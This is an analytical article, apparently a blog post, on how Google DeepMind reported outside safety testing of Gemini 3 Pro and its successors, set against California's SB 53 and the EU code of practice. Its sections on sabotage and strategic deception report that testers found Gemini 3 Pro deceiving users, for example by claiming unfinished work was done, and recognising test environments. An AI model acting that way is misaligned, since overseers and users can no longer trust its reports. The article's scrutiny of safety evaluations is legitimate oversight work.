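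In that report, Google DeepMind gives six outside findings in five domains, each in a few sentences next to its own results. For 2.5 Pro, it spent three pages mostly on how outsiders tested the model and left out their findings in some domains. The new report has a finding in every domain, including democratic harms, on which Google reported nothing in June. It describes the testing methods more briefly, in a sentence or two.

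The outside results also seem to have had more influence on Google's decisions. For CBRN, Google reported only internal evaluations in its Gemini 2.5 results. For Gemini 3 Pro, it writes that the outside findings "informed the CCL determination" and lists them among its reasons for releasing the model. It is hard to tell how much they influenced these decisions, because Google reports no case where they supported a different conclusion from its own.

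Google also considered whether the outside work had exposed weaknesses in how it assesses and mitigates risk, and concluded that the work "confirmed the effectiveness of the current approach". To confirm that, outsiders would have to examine the approach itself, such as the threat scenarios and where Google sets its thresholds, as well as test the model. Google doesn't describe any of them doing so.

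### An earlier version, on undisclosed terms

The outside groups tested what Google calls "a similar earlier version" of Gemini 3 Pro. Google gives no name or date for it. The table compares what Google disclosed about the testing of 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro.

| Detail | Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Preview 05-06 | "A similar earlier version" |
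| Duration | "A number of weeks" | No information |
| Access | Black-box, through AI Studio, with adjustable filters | No information |
| Payment | Google paid the groups | No information |
| Type of tester | Civil society and commercial organisations | "Specialist independent groups" |

The number of testers is uncertain because Google writes "third party evaluator(s)" throughout. The missing information on testers' access matters most, because several findings are that the model's answers lacked detail, and its safeguards could have caused that.

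Google argues that the findings carry over to the released model because its capability evaluations showed no "material capability change" between the two versions. Those evaluations cover coding, reasoning, languages and, in a way Google does not specify, the model's behaviour. The argument is reasonable for dangerous knowledge, where Google also ran limited extra tests on the final version. It is weaker for deception, because a late round of training could make a model more or less honest without changing its coding score. Google does not report that any outside group repeated a test on the final version.

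The arrangement has one clear advantage over the previous one. If the findings informed the decision to release the model, Google must have received at least some of them before the release. Nobody outside the company can establish whether that happened with 2.5 Pro.

### Chemical and biological risks

The outside testers ran a scenario-based red-teaming exercise on chemical and biological risks. They found the model might save time for technically trained users. For people with less training, it was of minimal use and sometimes of "negative utility", because its answers lacked detail and added little to public sources. Negative utility presumably means these users would have done better without the model, perhaps because it misled them in ways a trained person would have noticed.

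The comparison with public sources improves on the 2.5 Pro exercise, for which Google mentioned no such baseline. It still falls short of an uplift study, because Google doesn't say how the testers made the comparison or whether anyone attempted the same scenarios without the model.

Google DeepMind says the finding is consistent with its own evaluations, and in this case its internal red teaming supports that. Experts had a short answer for each stage of a scenario, written using only the internet, and tried to get a better one from the model. They too found that the benefit was mostly time saved.

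The outside testers, however, divided users by training, while the CCL concerns people with low to medium resources. A biology graduate with little money has training but few resources, so some of the people who would save time are among those the CCL covers. Google judged the saving too small to lead to extra harm at a severe scale. It may be right, but it doesn't publish an estimate of the time saved, and its wording is consistent with either a few hours or several months.

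Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 3*, read the results much as Google did, concluding that the model saves competent people time but doesn't make incompetent people competent. Google is relying on the model's lack of tacit knowledge, and Mowshowitz worried that the company had no good plan for noticing when that knowledge starts to appear.

In August, Google could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the CBRN CCL. Google says in the Gemini 3 Pro report that later analysis "confirmed" it had not. Google doesn't say whether the further outside testing it had promised for Deep Think contributed to that conclusion.

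### The laboratory trial with novices

Google cited preliminary results from the Panoplia Laboratories trial as part of its evidence that Gemini 3 Pro would not give dangerous uplift. The trial used the previous generation of Gemini and was separate from the External Safety Testing Program. Google gave no figures for the results, which annoyed Mowshowitz.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the full results three months later, on 18 February 2026, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. By then Panoplia had changed its name to Active Site, according to METR (2026), where one of the study's senior authors works.

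The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They came in for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet plus AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including the Gemini 2.5 series, and the other 76 to use only the internet. All participants worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using low-risk materials. They had no protocols and had to work out which equipment and reagents they needed. The staff who graded the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

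The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three, so there was no sign that AI helped. The single-task results in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* slightly favored the people with AI.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
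|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, though the one for growing cells came close. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

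The trial partly supports Google's position. It makes a very large effect on novices unlikely for the models of mid-2025. The developers had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions, so safeguards can't account for much of the result. But the researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and far fewer did. With so few completions, they would have had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. They warn that the results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk.

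Gemini's contribution also can't be separated from that of the other models, because participants could switch freely between the three companies' models. Many participants seem to have struggled to get good help from them. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. A later model, or a user with more practice, could do better without more knowledge of biology.

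The trial was not wholly independent of the industry. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, the forum, which Google DeepMind helped to found, funded the study together with Sentinel Bio, a charity that works on preventing pandemics. Each funder had a representative on the advisory board, which advised on the design and authorised publication, although Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design. The researchers registered their plans in advance and published their methods and figures under their own names. The trial concerns an older model, but readers can check it far more closely than anything from the testing programme.

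### Radiological and nuclear risks

Outside testers evaluated radiological and nuclear risks and rated Gemini 3 Pro's potential for malign misuse as moderate, on a scale of minimal, moderate, significant and catastrophic. Google reported no such rating for 2.5 Pro, so it is unclear whether the risk has risen.

Google DeepMind also calls this result consistent with its own evaluations, but its internal red team had found "minimal uplift" in both domains. "Minimal" is one step away from the testers' rating on their scale. The two findings may still be compatible, because misuse potential and uplift differ. A model that accurately explains something dangerous has some potential for misuse, but it gives no uplift if the same explanation is easy to find online. This is an inference, since Google doesn't explain what the steps on the scale mean.

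On nuclear risks, Google's own experts and the outside tests agree that the model falls short of the CCL, but again for different reasons. Google's experts found the model's answers generally accurate and actionable, but were reassured because they contained little that was not already on the web. According to the summary of the outside tests, the answers were not actionable or complete enough to give significant uplift. A future model with fuller answers would undermine the second reason but not the first.

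### Cyberattacks

The outside cyber testers used scenarios relevant to real operations and based their tasks loosely on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and the Unified Kill Chain, which breaks an attack into stages. They found that the model was faster than people at some tasks, such as using tools for a well-defined purpose and basic reverse engineering (figuring out how a program works without its source code). It did better on easy tasks than on hard ones.

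The comparison with people is useful, and Google had reported nothing like it from the outside tests of 2.5 Pro. But Google gives no times and doesn't say how skilled the people were. The second half of the finding adds almost nothing, since almost any model does better on easy tasks. Readers would want to know how many of the hard tasks Gemini 3 Pro completed.

Google DeepMind's cybersecurity team judged the outside results consistent with its own, although they appear to conflict with the model solving 11 of the 12 challenges labelled "hard" in Google's tests, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. Scoring explains part of the difference. Google gave the model 75 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if one succeeded, whereas the outside testers may have expected it to succeed more reliably. "Hard" also covers different kinds of task. Each of the 12 challenges tests one bottleneck,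 such as writing code to exploit a known flaw, and the model completed none of Google's 13 newer challenges, which require a whole chain of steps. If the outside testers' hard tasks were more like the newer challenges, the two sets of results agree. The results certainly don't conflict, but the outside finding is so vague that it would be consistent with almost any result.

Google built both sets of challenges with the same third party, which it doesn't name. This work is separate from the external testing, and Google doesn't say whether the company was also one of the testers. Google relied on preliminary results from the newer set to conclude that the model was still below the CCL, but it has published very little about those 13 challenges. Mowshowitz complained that the model had passed the old test and that Google was now pointing to a new one that nobody could see. He thought Gemini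 3 probably gave attackers substantial uplift and that Google was playing this down. He based this on the published material and Anthropic's recent reports on cyberattacks, and had run no test of his own.

Outside testers had probed 2.5 Pro for indirect prompt injection, but Google reports no such outside test for Gemini 3 Pro. Google says in its launch post, Pichai's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, that the new model resists these attacks better. The post also introduces an agent that can organise a user's email, which exposes the model to them.

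Google also mentions "external red team efforts" against its safeguards, including attempts to jailbreak the model, and says it uses the feedback to improve the safeguards. It doesn't give the results, which would have been valuable for two reasons. Google lists vulnerability to jailbreaks as one of the model's two main risks in the Google DeepMind model card, and it relies on safeguards to reduce the cyber risk now that the model is over the alert threshold.

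### Extremism and harm to democracy

In its section on harmful manipulation, Google reports an outside test that used about 75,000 prompts. The testers, who focused mainly on malicious use of the model, found a low overall rate of "overtly harmful" responses. Experts had validated the classifier that sorted the responses.

Google doesn't give the rate. If it was 1%, the model produced about 750 overtly harmful replies, and if it was 0.1%, about 75. An overall rate can also hide a bad result on one subject, and it depends on how many of the prompts asked for something harmful. Mowshowitz called it "maddening" that Google withheld numbers in this domain, and suspected that they were bad. Companies also withhold harmless figures, so the omission doesn't show that the rate was bad, but Google has given no reason for it.

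The test also has little to do with the CCL under which Google reports it. That CCL concerns a model's power to change people's beliefs and behaviour. An extremist leaflet is harmful even if it persuades nobody, and a model may be very good at manipulating people without ever writing one. Google DeepMind accurately calls the results "a useful complement" to its own and doesn't claim that the two are consistent.

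Google's internal tests addressed manipulation more directly than the outside tests did. Google measured how often the model used manipulative techniques and, in its study with 610 participants, whether the model changed people's minds. It treats the second measure as the important one for the CCL, and Google DeepMind (2026) later described evaluations of this kind as the foundation of its testing for manipulation. As Mowshowitz pointed out, the outside testers examined only the model's tendencies, not its effect on people. A study with hundreds of participants is expensive to repeat, but an outside one would have been worth paying for because this was the domain where Google called its own methods nascent.

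In Google's internal tests, versions of Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than 2.5 Pro did, both when Google told the model to persuade someone and when Google asked it only to help the person decide. Google saw no evidence that this made the model more effective.

A later test by researchers outside Google's programme gave a much worse impression of the model. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked recent models to persuade people on harmful subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied on the extreme topics, but Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any persuasion request in the evaluation, without a jailbreak.

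Both results could be right. Kowal and colleagues asked for persuasion directly, while many of the 75,000 prompts may have been milder or less direct, and the model's settings may have differed. But anyone who read only Google's summary would conclude that Gemini 3 Pro seldom helps extremists, which seems wrong for at least one obvious kind of request.

### Sabotage of AI research

AI companies increasingly use their models to help build the next ones. A model with aims of its own could secretly sabotage the research, for instance by weakening a safety test of its successor. Outside testers ran a suite of evaluations to see whether Gemini 3 Pro could cause catastrophic harm in this way while Google used it for its own research.

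External testers found that Gemini 3 Pro was better at sabotage than earlier Gemini models but did not consistently succeed at complex, multi-step tasks. They thought it unlikely that the model could cause a catastrophe by itself through sabotage inside the company. Google DeepMind's experts agreed, noting that the model could not yet reliably carry out a complex act of sabotage from start to finish without intervention.

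Google says this is consistent with its internal results, but it reports no internal test of sabotage. In the same domain, Google used RE-Bench, which measures how well a model does machine-learning research. Gemini 3 Pro scored about twice as high as the 2.5 models on two tasks and similarly on the others. This is indirect evidence about sabotage, relevant because a model that is better at research could presumably be better at sabotage.

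Google tested Gemini 3 Pro for stealth, the ability to pursue a goal without attracting suspicion, and situational awareness, the ability to work out and use the details of its own setting. Google considers both necessary for serious sabotage. The model solved one of four stealth challenges and three of eleven situational awareness challenges, and Google concluded that it performed broadly like the Gemini 2.5 models.

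Google and the external testers agree about the level of risk but seem to disagree about the trend. The external testers found an increase in the model's ability to sabotage research, while Google's stealth tests showed almost no increase and, on one challenge, a clear drop. The external tests could be more realistic, or the model could have become better at research without becoming stealthier. Google doesn't discuss the difference. The trend matters because the only reassurance in this domain is that the model isn't capable enough yet. Knowing the size of the increase would help readers estimate how long that will last.

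Mowshowitz accepted the conclusion but found it odd that Google had used outside testers here. He would have expected a company to test everything itself and then add outside tests in the most important areas. Sabotage inside Google seems a reasonable area to choose, though, because outsiders normally cannot see how a company uses its models internally, and a company in a hurry has an interest in believing that its research assistant is trustworthy.

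### Strategic deception

The most unfavourable outside finding concerns honesty. Testers put Gemini 3 Pro in situations where it could gain an advantage through deception, scheming or sabotage. Some tests measured whether it would deceive a user or developer about what it had done, such as by skipping a step and then reporting the job finished. Others simulated AI research inside a company and measured whether the model would sabotage the work when nobody was monitoring it.

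The testers found "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google deserves some credit for publishing this, since for 2.5 Pro it reported only on the model's ability to scheme, not its tendency to. But it doesn't describe the circumstances, give a rate or compare the model with any other. It also leaves out the result of the other group of tests, so readers learn that the model became more able to sabotage research but not how often it did so when it had the chance.

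Google DeepMind's experts reviewed the tests and concluded that deceptive behaviour could affect "user experience" in rare situations during agentic use. They thought severe harm very unlikely because the model is not good enough at stealth and situational awareness.

The step from "limited" to "rare" is questionable, because the particular conditions under which the testers found deception may be narrow but common. One such condition could be a task that the model can't complete, which agents often encounter. Even rare behaviour adds up when, by the figures in Pichai's launch post, more than 650 million people use the Gemini app each month and 13 million developers have built something with Google's models. The term "user experience" also understates the problem when a program misleads people about what it has done with their files or money.

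The argument about severe harm is stronger, because a model that can't hide its actions will probably get caught before it does something catastrophic. Mowshowitz agreed that the model posed no catastrophic risk but disagreed with the explanation. He thought a highly capable model with badly wrong aims would be dangerous even if it were poor at stealth, and that deception does practical harm long before it becomes catastrophic.

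The model may also have recognised that it was being tested. In its own evaluations, Google found a number of transcripts in which Gemini 3 Pro showed that it recognised the environment as artificial, but no case of it deliberately underperforming. If the model recognised the outside tests too, it might have behaved better than it would in real use, or treated deception as part of a game and behaved worse. Google doesn't say whether the outside testers looked for this.

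Google does not claim that the deception finding is consistent with its own results, and it had few results to compare it with. Its stealth challenges give the model a devious goal and measure how well it does, but they do not test whether the model would deceive anyone without such a goal. The outside work was therefore the main evidence on whether it would. That work is unlikely to have stopped the release, because Google still treats misalignment as an exploratory area and has set no explicit criteria for how much of this risk it will accept.

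### Who the testers were

Google names no outside tester in the model card or the FSF report. Mowshowitz criticised the lack of third-party reports and the missing numbers. The complaint about unnamed testers has become associated with his post, but it came from a reader's comment under it. The reader was disappointed by how little anyone knew about the external testing and could not understand why Google did not name the institutions. The reader suggested that known testers could at least confirm the basic facts on release day, even if their full reports took longer.

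Google had already published some names in Pichai's launch post, which says that UK AISI was among the bodies with early access to the model and that Apollo Research, Vaultis, Dreadnode and others in the industry assessed it independently. SiliconANGLE (2025) repeated the three company names in an article dated 18 November, so Google did not add them to the post later. The Mobile Indian's *Google introduces Gemini 3 as its most intelligent model yet* also names UK AISI, and calls the companies' work "audits", a stronger claim than Google had made.

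The reader's complaint was therefore fair about the safety documents but mistaken about Google's public statements as a whole. The launch post refers readers to the model card for more information about the testing, but the card mentions no outside testers and links to a report that doesn't name any. Someone who started with the safety documents would have had no reason to look for the names in a product announcement.

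The December post by Isaac and Larter named the same three companies, so it added little about who had tested the model, but it announced a new agreement with UK AISI. Google will share non-public models, data and ideas with the institute, and the two will publish joint research on subjects such as monitoring a model's reasoning. That could make more of their work public, though the post does not promise reports on tests of particular models.

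According to the launch post, UK AISI got "early access" to Gemini 3 Pro, presumably before the launch, whereas it received 2.5 Pro only after release. Google doesn't say what the institute did with the access or what it found. In the post, Google mentions the institute separately from the companies that made assessments, so it may not be among the "specialist independent groups" whose findings are in the FSF report.

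Google also doesn't say which company produced which finding. The companies' specialities suggest that the results on deception and sabotage came from Apollo Research and those on hacking from Dreadnode. The guess is probably right for Apollo, because its *Scheming research* lists assessments of other companies' models on nearly the same subjects, namely strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. But as of August 2026 the list had entries for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and none for Gemini. Apollo dates one of the OpenAI entries 18 November 2025, the day Google released Gemini 3 Pro.

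The gap doesn't show that Apollo did no work on Gemini 3 Pro. The list covers only assessments that appear in companies' system cards, their equivalent of Google's safety documents, and Google's documents don't mention Apollo. Because the system cards name Apollo, readers can see what it examined in each listed model and read a finding in its own words. For Claude Opus 4.6, they can also see that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment.

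## Later Gemini 3 releases and the reporting rules of 2026

The November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro remained Google's main account of outside testing for most of the following year. In July 2026 it was still the only safety report on Google DeepMind's frontier safety page, although the company had released several newer models, some of them stronger.

The table covers seven later models in the series, with dates from Google DeepMind's list of model cards. It leaves out Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and the models made for images, video and audio.

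| Model | Date of card | Google's basis for its verdict on severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 Flash | 17 December 2025 | Results for 3 Pro |
| 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | Full new evaluation |
| 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 March 2026 | Results for 3.1 Pro |
| 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | Results for 3.1 Pro, plus new cyber tests |
| 3.6 Flash | 21 July 2026 | Results for 3.1 Pro, plus new cyber tests |
| 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | Full new evaluation |
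| 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 | Results for 3.7 Flash |

None of the seven cards explicitly reports an outside safety test. In each, Google describes red teaming by specialist teams outside the model's development team, much as it did for Gemini 3 Pro. The model card *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (Google DeepMind, 2026) adds that these teams belong to Google's own Trust & Safety organisation.

### Reusing the results of a stronger model

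Google released Gemini 3 Flash a month after 3 Pro and did not repeat the Frontier Safety Framework evaluations. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) states that 3 Pro reached no Critical Capability Level and that Flash is less capable, so Flash is unlikely to reach one either. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026) used the same argument in March for a low-cost model, with 3.1 Pro as the stronger model.

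As with the Gemini 2.5 family, this reasoning is sound for most kinds of misuse, and the outside findings on 3 Pro carry over to Flash. It is weaker for risks that don't grow with capability, such as dishonesty. The most unfavourable outside finding on 3 Pro was its tendency to deceive strategically in some circumstances, and a less capable model isn't necessarily more honest. Google built 3 Flash on the "reasoning foundation" of 3 Pro, so Flash may well have inherited the tendency, but the Flash card doesn't indicate whether it did.

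### Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model without a reported outside test

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes the model as the company's most advanced for complex tasks and says it significantly outperforms 3 Pro on a range of benchmarks. Google therefore ran its full set of severe-risk evaluations again, mostly in Deep Think mode, and concluded that the model had reached no CCL. The card doesn't mention any outside group. For more detail on the evaluations, it refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report, published three months earlier.

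As with 2.5 Pro, Google relies on what it calls a "safety buffer", the assumption that one model's result below an alert threshold covers models built before the next round of tests. This could justify a gap between tests in four of the five risk domains, but not in cybersecurity, where 3 Pro had already crossed the threshold. Google therefore did extra cyber testing on 3.1 Pro.

Google doesn't cite the buffer as the reason for the missing outside tests. It would be an odd reason, since Google evidently thought 3.1 Pro had changed enough to need a full internal evaluation. The External Safety Testing Program is supposed to cover the most capable models with the largest jumps in capability, so 3.1 Pro looks like a natural candidate unless Google considered this jump too small. Outsiders may still have tested 3.1 Pro, since Google didn't disclose the outside tests of Gemini 2.0 Pro until four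 months after that model's release.

If outside testers did not examine Gemini 3.1 Pro, readers have to judge how far the outside findings on 3 Pro still apply to it, which varies by domain. They apply best to harmful manipulation, because in its own studies Google found the same maximum effect on people's beliefs for both models, an odds ratio of 3.6 compared with a method that used no AI.

Google DeepMind reports that 3.1 Pro is more capable in cybersecurity than 3 Pro but does not say by how much. External testers found that 3 Pro did better on easy tasks than on hard ones, but this is too vague to show how many of the hard tasks 3.1 Pro would complete. Deep Think mode did not add to the cybersecurity risk, because it performed considerably worse than the ordinary mode once Google accounted for its higher running cost.

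The CBRN findings also look less secure. The outside tests of 3 Pro were reassuring on nuclear risks partly because the model's answers were not actionable or complete enough. Google describes the CBRN information from 3.1 Pro as "highly accurate and actionable", and its argument for safety relies on that information being neither new nor complete enough at critical stages of an attack.

The largest doubt concerns deception. Google had argued that the deceptive tendency outside testers found in 3 Pro was very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model was poor at stealth and situational awareness. 3.1 Pro has similar stealth results but is stronger in situational awareness. It succeeded almost every time on three challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently, including one on how often it was under oversight, though it was inconsistent on others and stayed below the alert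 threshold. This improvement weakens one of the two reasons Google gave for considering severe harm very unlikely, and Google reports no new measurement of how often the model deceives.

Outside testers had also thought 3 Pro unlikely to cause a catastrophe by sabotaging AI research at Google, because it didn't consistently succeed at complex tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks scored relative to human performance, the average rose from 1.04 for 3 Pro to 1.27 for 3.1 Pro. In one task, 3.1 Pro cut a training script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, while the human reference solution took 94. Although RE-Bench tests research skill rather than sabotage, the improvement suggests that the outside testers' conclusion needed checking again.

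### Flash models that outperformed the reference model

From May 2026, Google could no longer argue that its new Flash models were simply weaker. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports higher scores for 3.5 Flash than for the larger 3.1 Pro on several practical tasks, including 76.2% against 70.3% on a command-line coding test and 57.9% against 43.0% on financial analysis. 3.5 Flash scored lower than 3.1 Pro on Humanity's Last Exam and on abstract puzzles.

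Google therefore changed its argument, writing that 3.5 Flash had no "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" compared with 3.1 Pro in the areas covered by the framework. This is reasonable in principle, because a model can be better at financial analysis without being better at helping to build a weapon. But it depends on Google's judgment of which improvements matter, whereas readers could roughly check the earlier "less capable" claim against public benchmarks.

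The argument is harder to accept for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Google DeepMind reports that the model scored 63.9% on MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, against 42.6% for 3.1 Pro, and 49% against 12% on a test of long software projects. Machine-learning research is one of the framework's domains, yet Google reports extra tests only for cybersecurity. Google may have a good explanation, such as that 3.1 Pro was much stronger in the Deep Think mode used for the safety evaluation than in the benchmark comparison, but it doesn't give one in the card.

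Google compared 3.6 Flash directly with 3.1 Pro rather than with 3.5 Flash, so a series of small improvements could not add up unnoticed.

To find outside testing, a reader of the July 3.6 Flash card has to follow a link to the 3.1 Pro card and another from there to the Gemini 3 Pro report. That report covers outside tests of an unnamed version of 3 Pro from before the model's November release.

### Gemini 3.7 and 3.8 Flash

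Three weeks after the 3.6 Flash card, Google published one for 3.7 Flash with a full evaluation under the April 2026 version of its framework. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), the model reached the alert thresholds for CBRN risks and cybersecurity but did not reach any CCL.

The CBRN result came from expert red teaming, which found a modest uplift over the web. Some experts got accurate, actionable information for every stage of an attack in both scenarios tested. Google still placed the model below the CCL because average scores were modest and the experts had to steer the model explicitly to get certain details. Outside testers had judged 3 Pro of minimal use to people with less training because its answers lacked detail. That finding may still hold for beginners, but it is a poor guide to what experts could get from the series by August.

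The result also raises a question about 3.6 Flash, on which 3.7 Flash is based. Google had cleared 3.6 Flash because 3.1 Pro had tested below the CBRN threshold. Either 3.7 Flash improved a great deal in a short time, or 3.6 Flash was already close to the threshold or over it, or Google's tests had become more sensitive. Scores on two biology benchmarks rose by only a few percentage points from 3.6 Flash to 3.7 Flash, which is weak evidence against the first explanation.

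Google doesn't say whether the experts were employees or outsiders. For Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, it used a panel of both and gave the numbers. Google also published a separate FSF report for Gemini 3.7. The 3.7 Flash card doesn't mention outside groups, but that is only weak evidence that they weren't involved, because Google put all the outside findings for 3 Pro in the FSF report and none in the card.

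According to the card, Google found that 3.7 Flash could recognise when it was in a testing environment but could not get around the restrictions there. Future outside testers who want to know how such a model behaves in ordinary use will have to make their tests harder to recognise.

Google then relied on the 3.7 Flash results for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), again because it saw no material increase in the relevant domains. *Gemini 3.8 Flash brings near-frontier reasoning to a workhorse model*, an article on the trade site i-SCOOP, credits the 3.8 models' improved resistance to prompt injection to measurements by Gray Swan, an AI security company whose involvement the card does not mention. The measurements would count as external testing only if Gray Swan ran the test itself, and it is unclear whether it did or whether Google ran a test that Gray Swan had built.

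### A blind test by named outsiders

Google DeepMind (2026) announced a different kind of outside test on 27 August 2026. Four partners would test a Gemini Flash-Lite model: the Singapore AI Safety Institute, a government-backed body; OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software; AVERI, an institute that works on auditing AI; and MLCommons, an industry group that produces benchmarks.

Google calls the test "double-blind". The partners' confidential questions stay inside a cryptographically protected environment, so nobody can use them to train or otherwise prepare a later model for the test. This could also make it easier for a government body to test a company's model with sensitive questions without sharing them with the company.

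The test is also unusual because it uses a Flash-Lite model, a kind that Google's external programme had left out in earlier generations. The method keeps the questions secret but doesn't determine who may publish the answers. It also works best for structured evaluations and would not replace the experts who spend days trying to get a plan out of a model.

### Gemini 4 Argon

With Gemini 4, outside testing returned to the report on a new flagship model after being absent from the 3.1 Pro card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, has a general section on independent external safety testing, separate ones of roughly a page each for CBRN risks, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation, and another on work with other third parties. Argon was the only Gemini 4 model on Google DeepMind's card list in late November.

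### What California requires

The pledges of 2023 and 2024 were voluntary. Two newer sets of rules deal directly with outside evaluators, and both applied by the time Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its fuller duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. When such a developer releases a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an existing one, it must publish a transparency report no later than the release. A model card can serve as the report. It has to summarise:

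- the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk under its own safety framework
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved
- other steps the developer took under the framework for that model

The law does not require companies to use outside evaluators. A company that used none can presumably comply with the third item by saying so. The law also does not require companies to disclose the evaluators' names, methods or findings, but a summary stating only that some evaluators were involved would hardly describe the extent of their involvement.

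A developer may remove material to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

### What the European code requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025, has stricter testing requirements but requires less public disclosure. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Google announced on 30 July 2025 that it would sign, and did so. The Act's duties for new general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and its original timetable gave the European Commission the power to enforce them a year later.

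The code's safety chapter covers the most advanced models and names four risks for all of them: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. Signatories are to have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each risk, in addition to their own tests. There are two exceptions:

1. The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through the process. Among other conditions, it should score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
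2. The company looked for qualified evaluators early and could not find any. It then has to allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The company gives the EU's AI Office a report on each model. It includes any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, or explains why the company used none. The company publishes only a summary, and only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

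Under the code, signatories are also to offer independent evaluators free access to the model after its release, including a version with as few safeguards as possible, unless the first exception applies. Access to such a version would be deeper than any Google is known to have given its testers, who worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its refusal training in place. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer, also lists independent external assessors under monitoring after release.

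### The 3.1 Pro card against the two sets of rules

| Source | Requirement | Gemini 3.1 Pro card |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Summary of risk assessments | Present for five domains |
| SB 53 | Results | Present, mostly in words |
| SB 53 | Extent of third-party involvement | Nothing on 3.1 Pro; link to the 3 Pro report |
| SB 53 | Other steps under the framework | Brief mention of mitigations and extra cyber tests |
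| EU code | Outside evaluation for each risk, or an exception | No information |
| EU code | Evaluators' reports, or reasons for having none | No information, but due only to the AI Office |
| EU code | Public summary of results and mitigations, where needed | Present in outline |

The card falls short of the Californian law in the third row. The law covers assessments of the model being released, but the outside testing described in the linked November report was done on 3 Pro. Google might argue that linking to that report is enough. If it thinks the testing still counts for 3.1 Pro, it could say so and explain why, as it does when it reuses its own results for a Flash model.

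Google could instead argue that 3.1 Pro isn't a new model, since its framework treats versions from the same main training run as one model. But the law also covers substantially modified versions, and a model that "significantly outperforms" its predecessor would be hard to describe as only slightly modified. Google doesn't disclose in the card how much computing went into 3.1 Pro, but as the company's leading model of early 2026, it very probably exceeded the limit.

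None of this establishes a violation. Google could have published the missing sentence elsewhere on its website, and then the only complaint would be that the card doesn't link to it. A launch post that named the testers, like the one for Gemini 3 Pro, might also partly meet the requirement. A confidential filing would not meet it, because the law requires the transparency report to be public. Large developers have a separate duty to send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

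Google may have satisfied the EU code's rules on testing by giving the AI Office a confidential report on 3.1 Pro with outside evaluations that it has never mentioned in public. Without such evaluations, it would need an exception for each risk. The "similarly safe" exception is plausible for manipulation, where the main published result did not change. It looks weak for cyberattacks, because Google reports an increase in capability, and doubtful for loss of control, given the gains in situational awareness and AI research. The other exception would be hard for Google to use, because it had named several outside testers of 3 Pro only three months earlier.

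The Argon report appeared two months after enforcement was due to begin in Europe, and its title resembles the code's term "Safety and Security Model Report". Google may have organised it with the code in mind. The version for the AI Office could contain the evaluators' own reports, which the public has not seen for any Gemini model.
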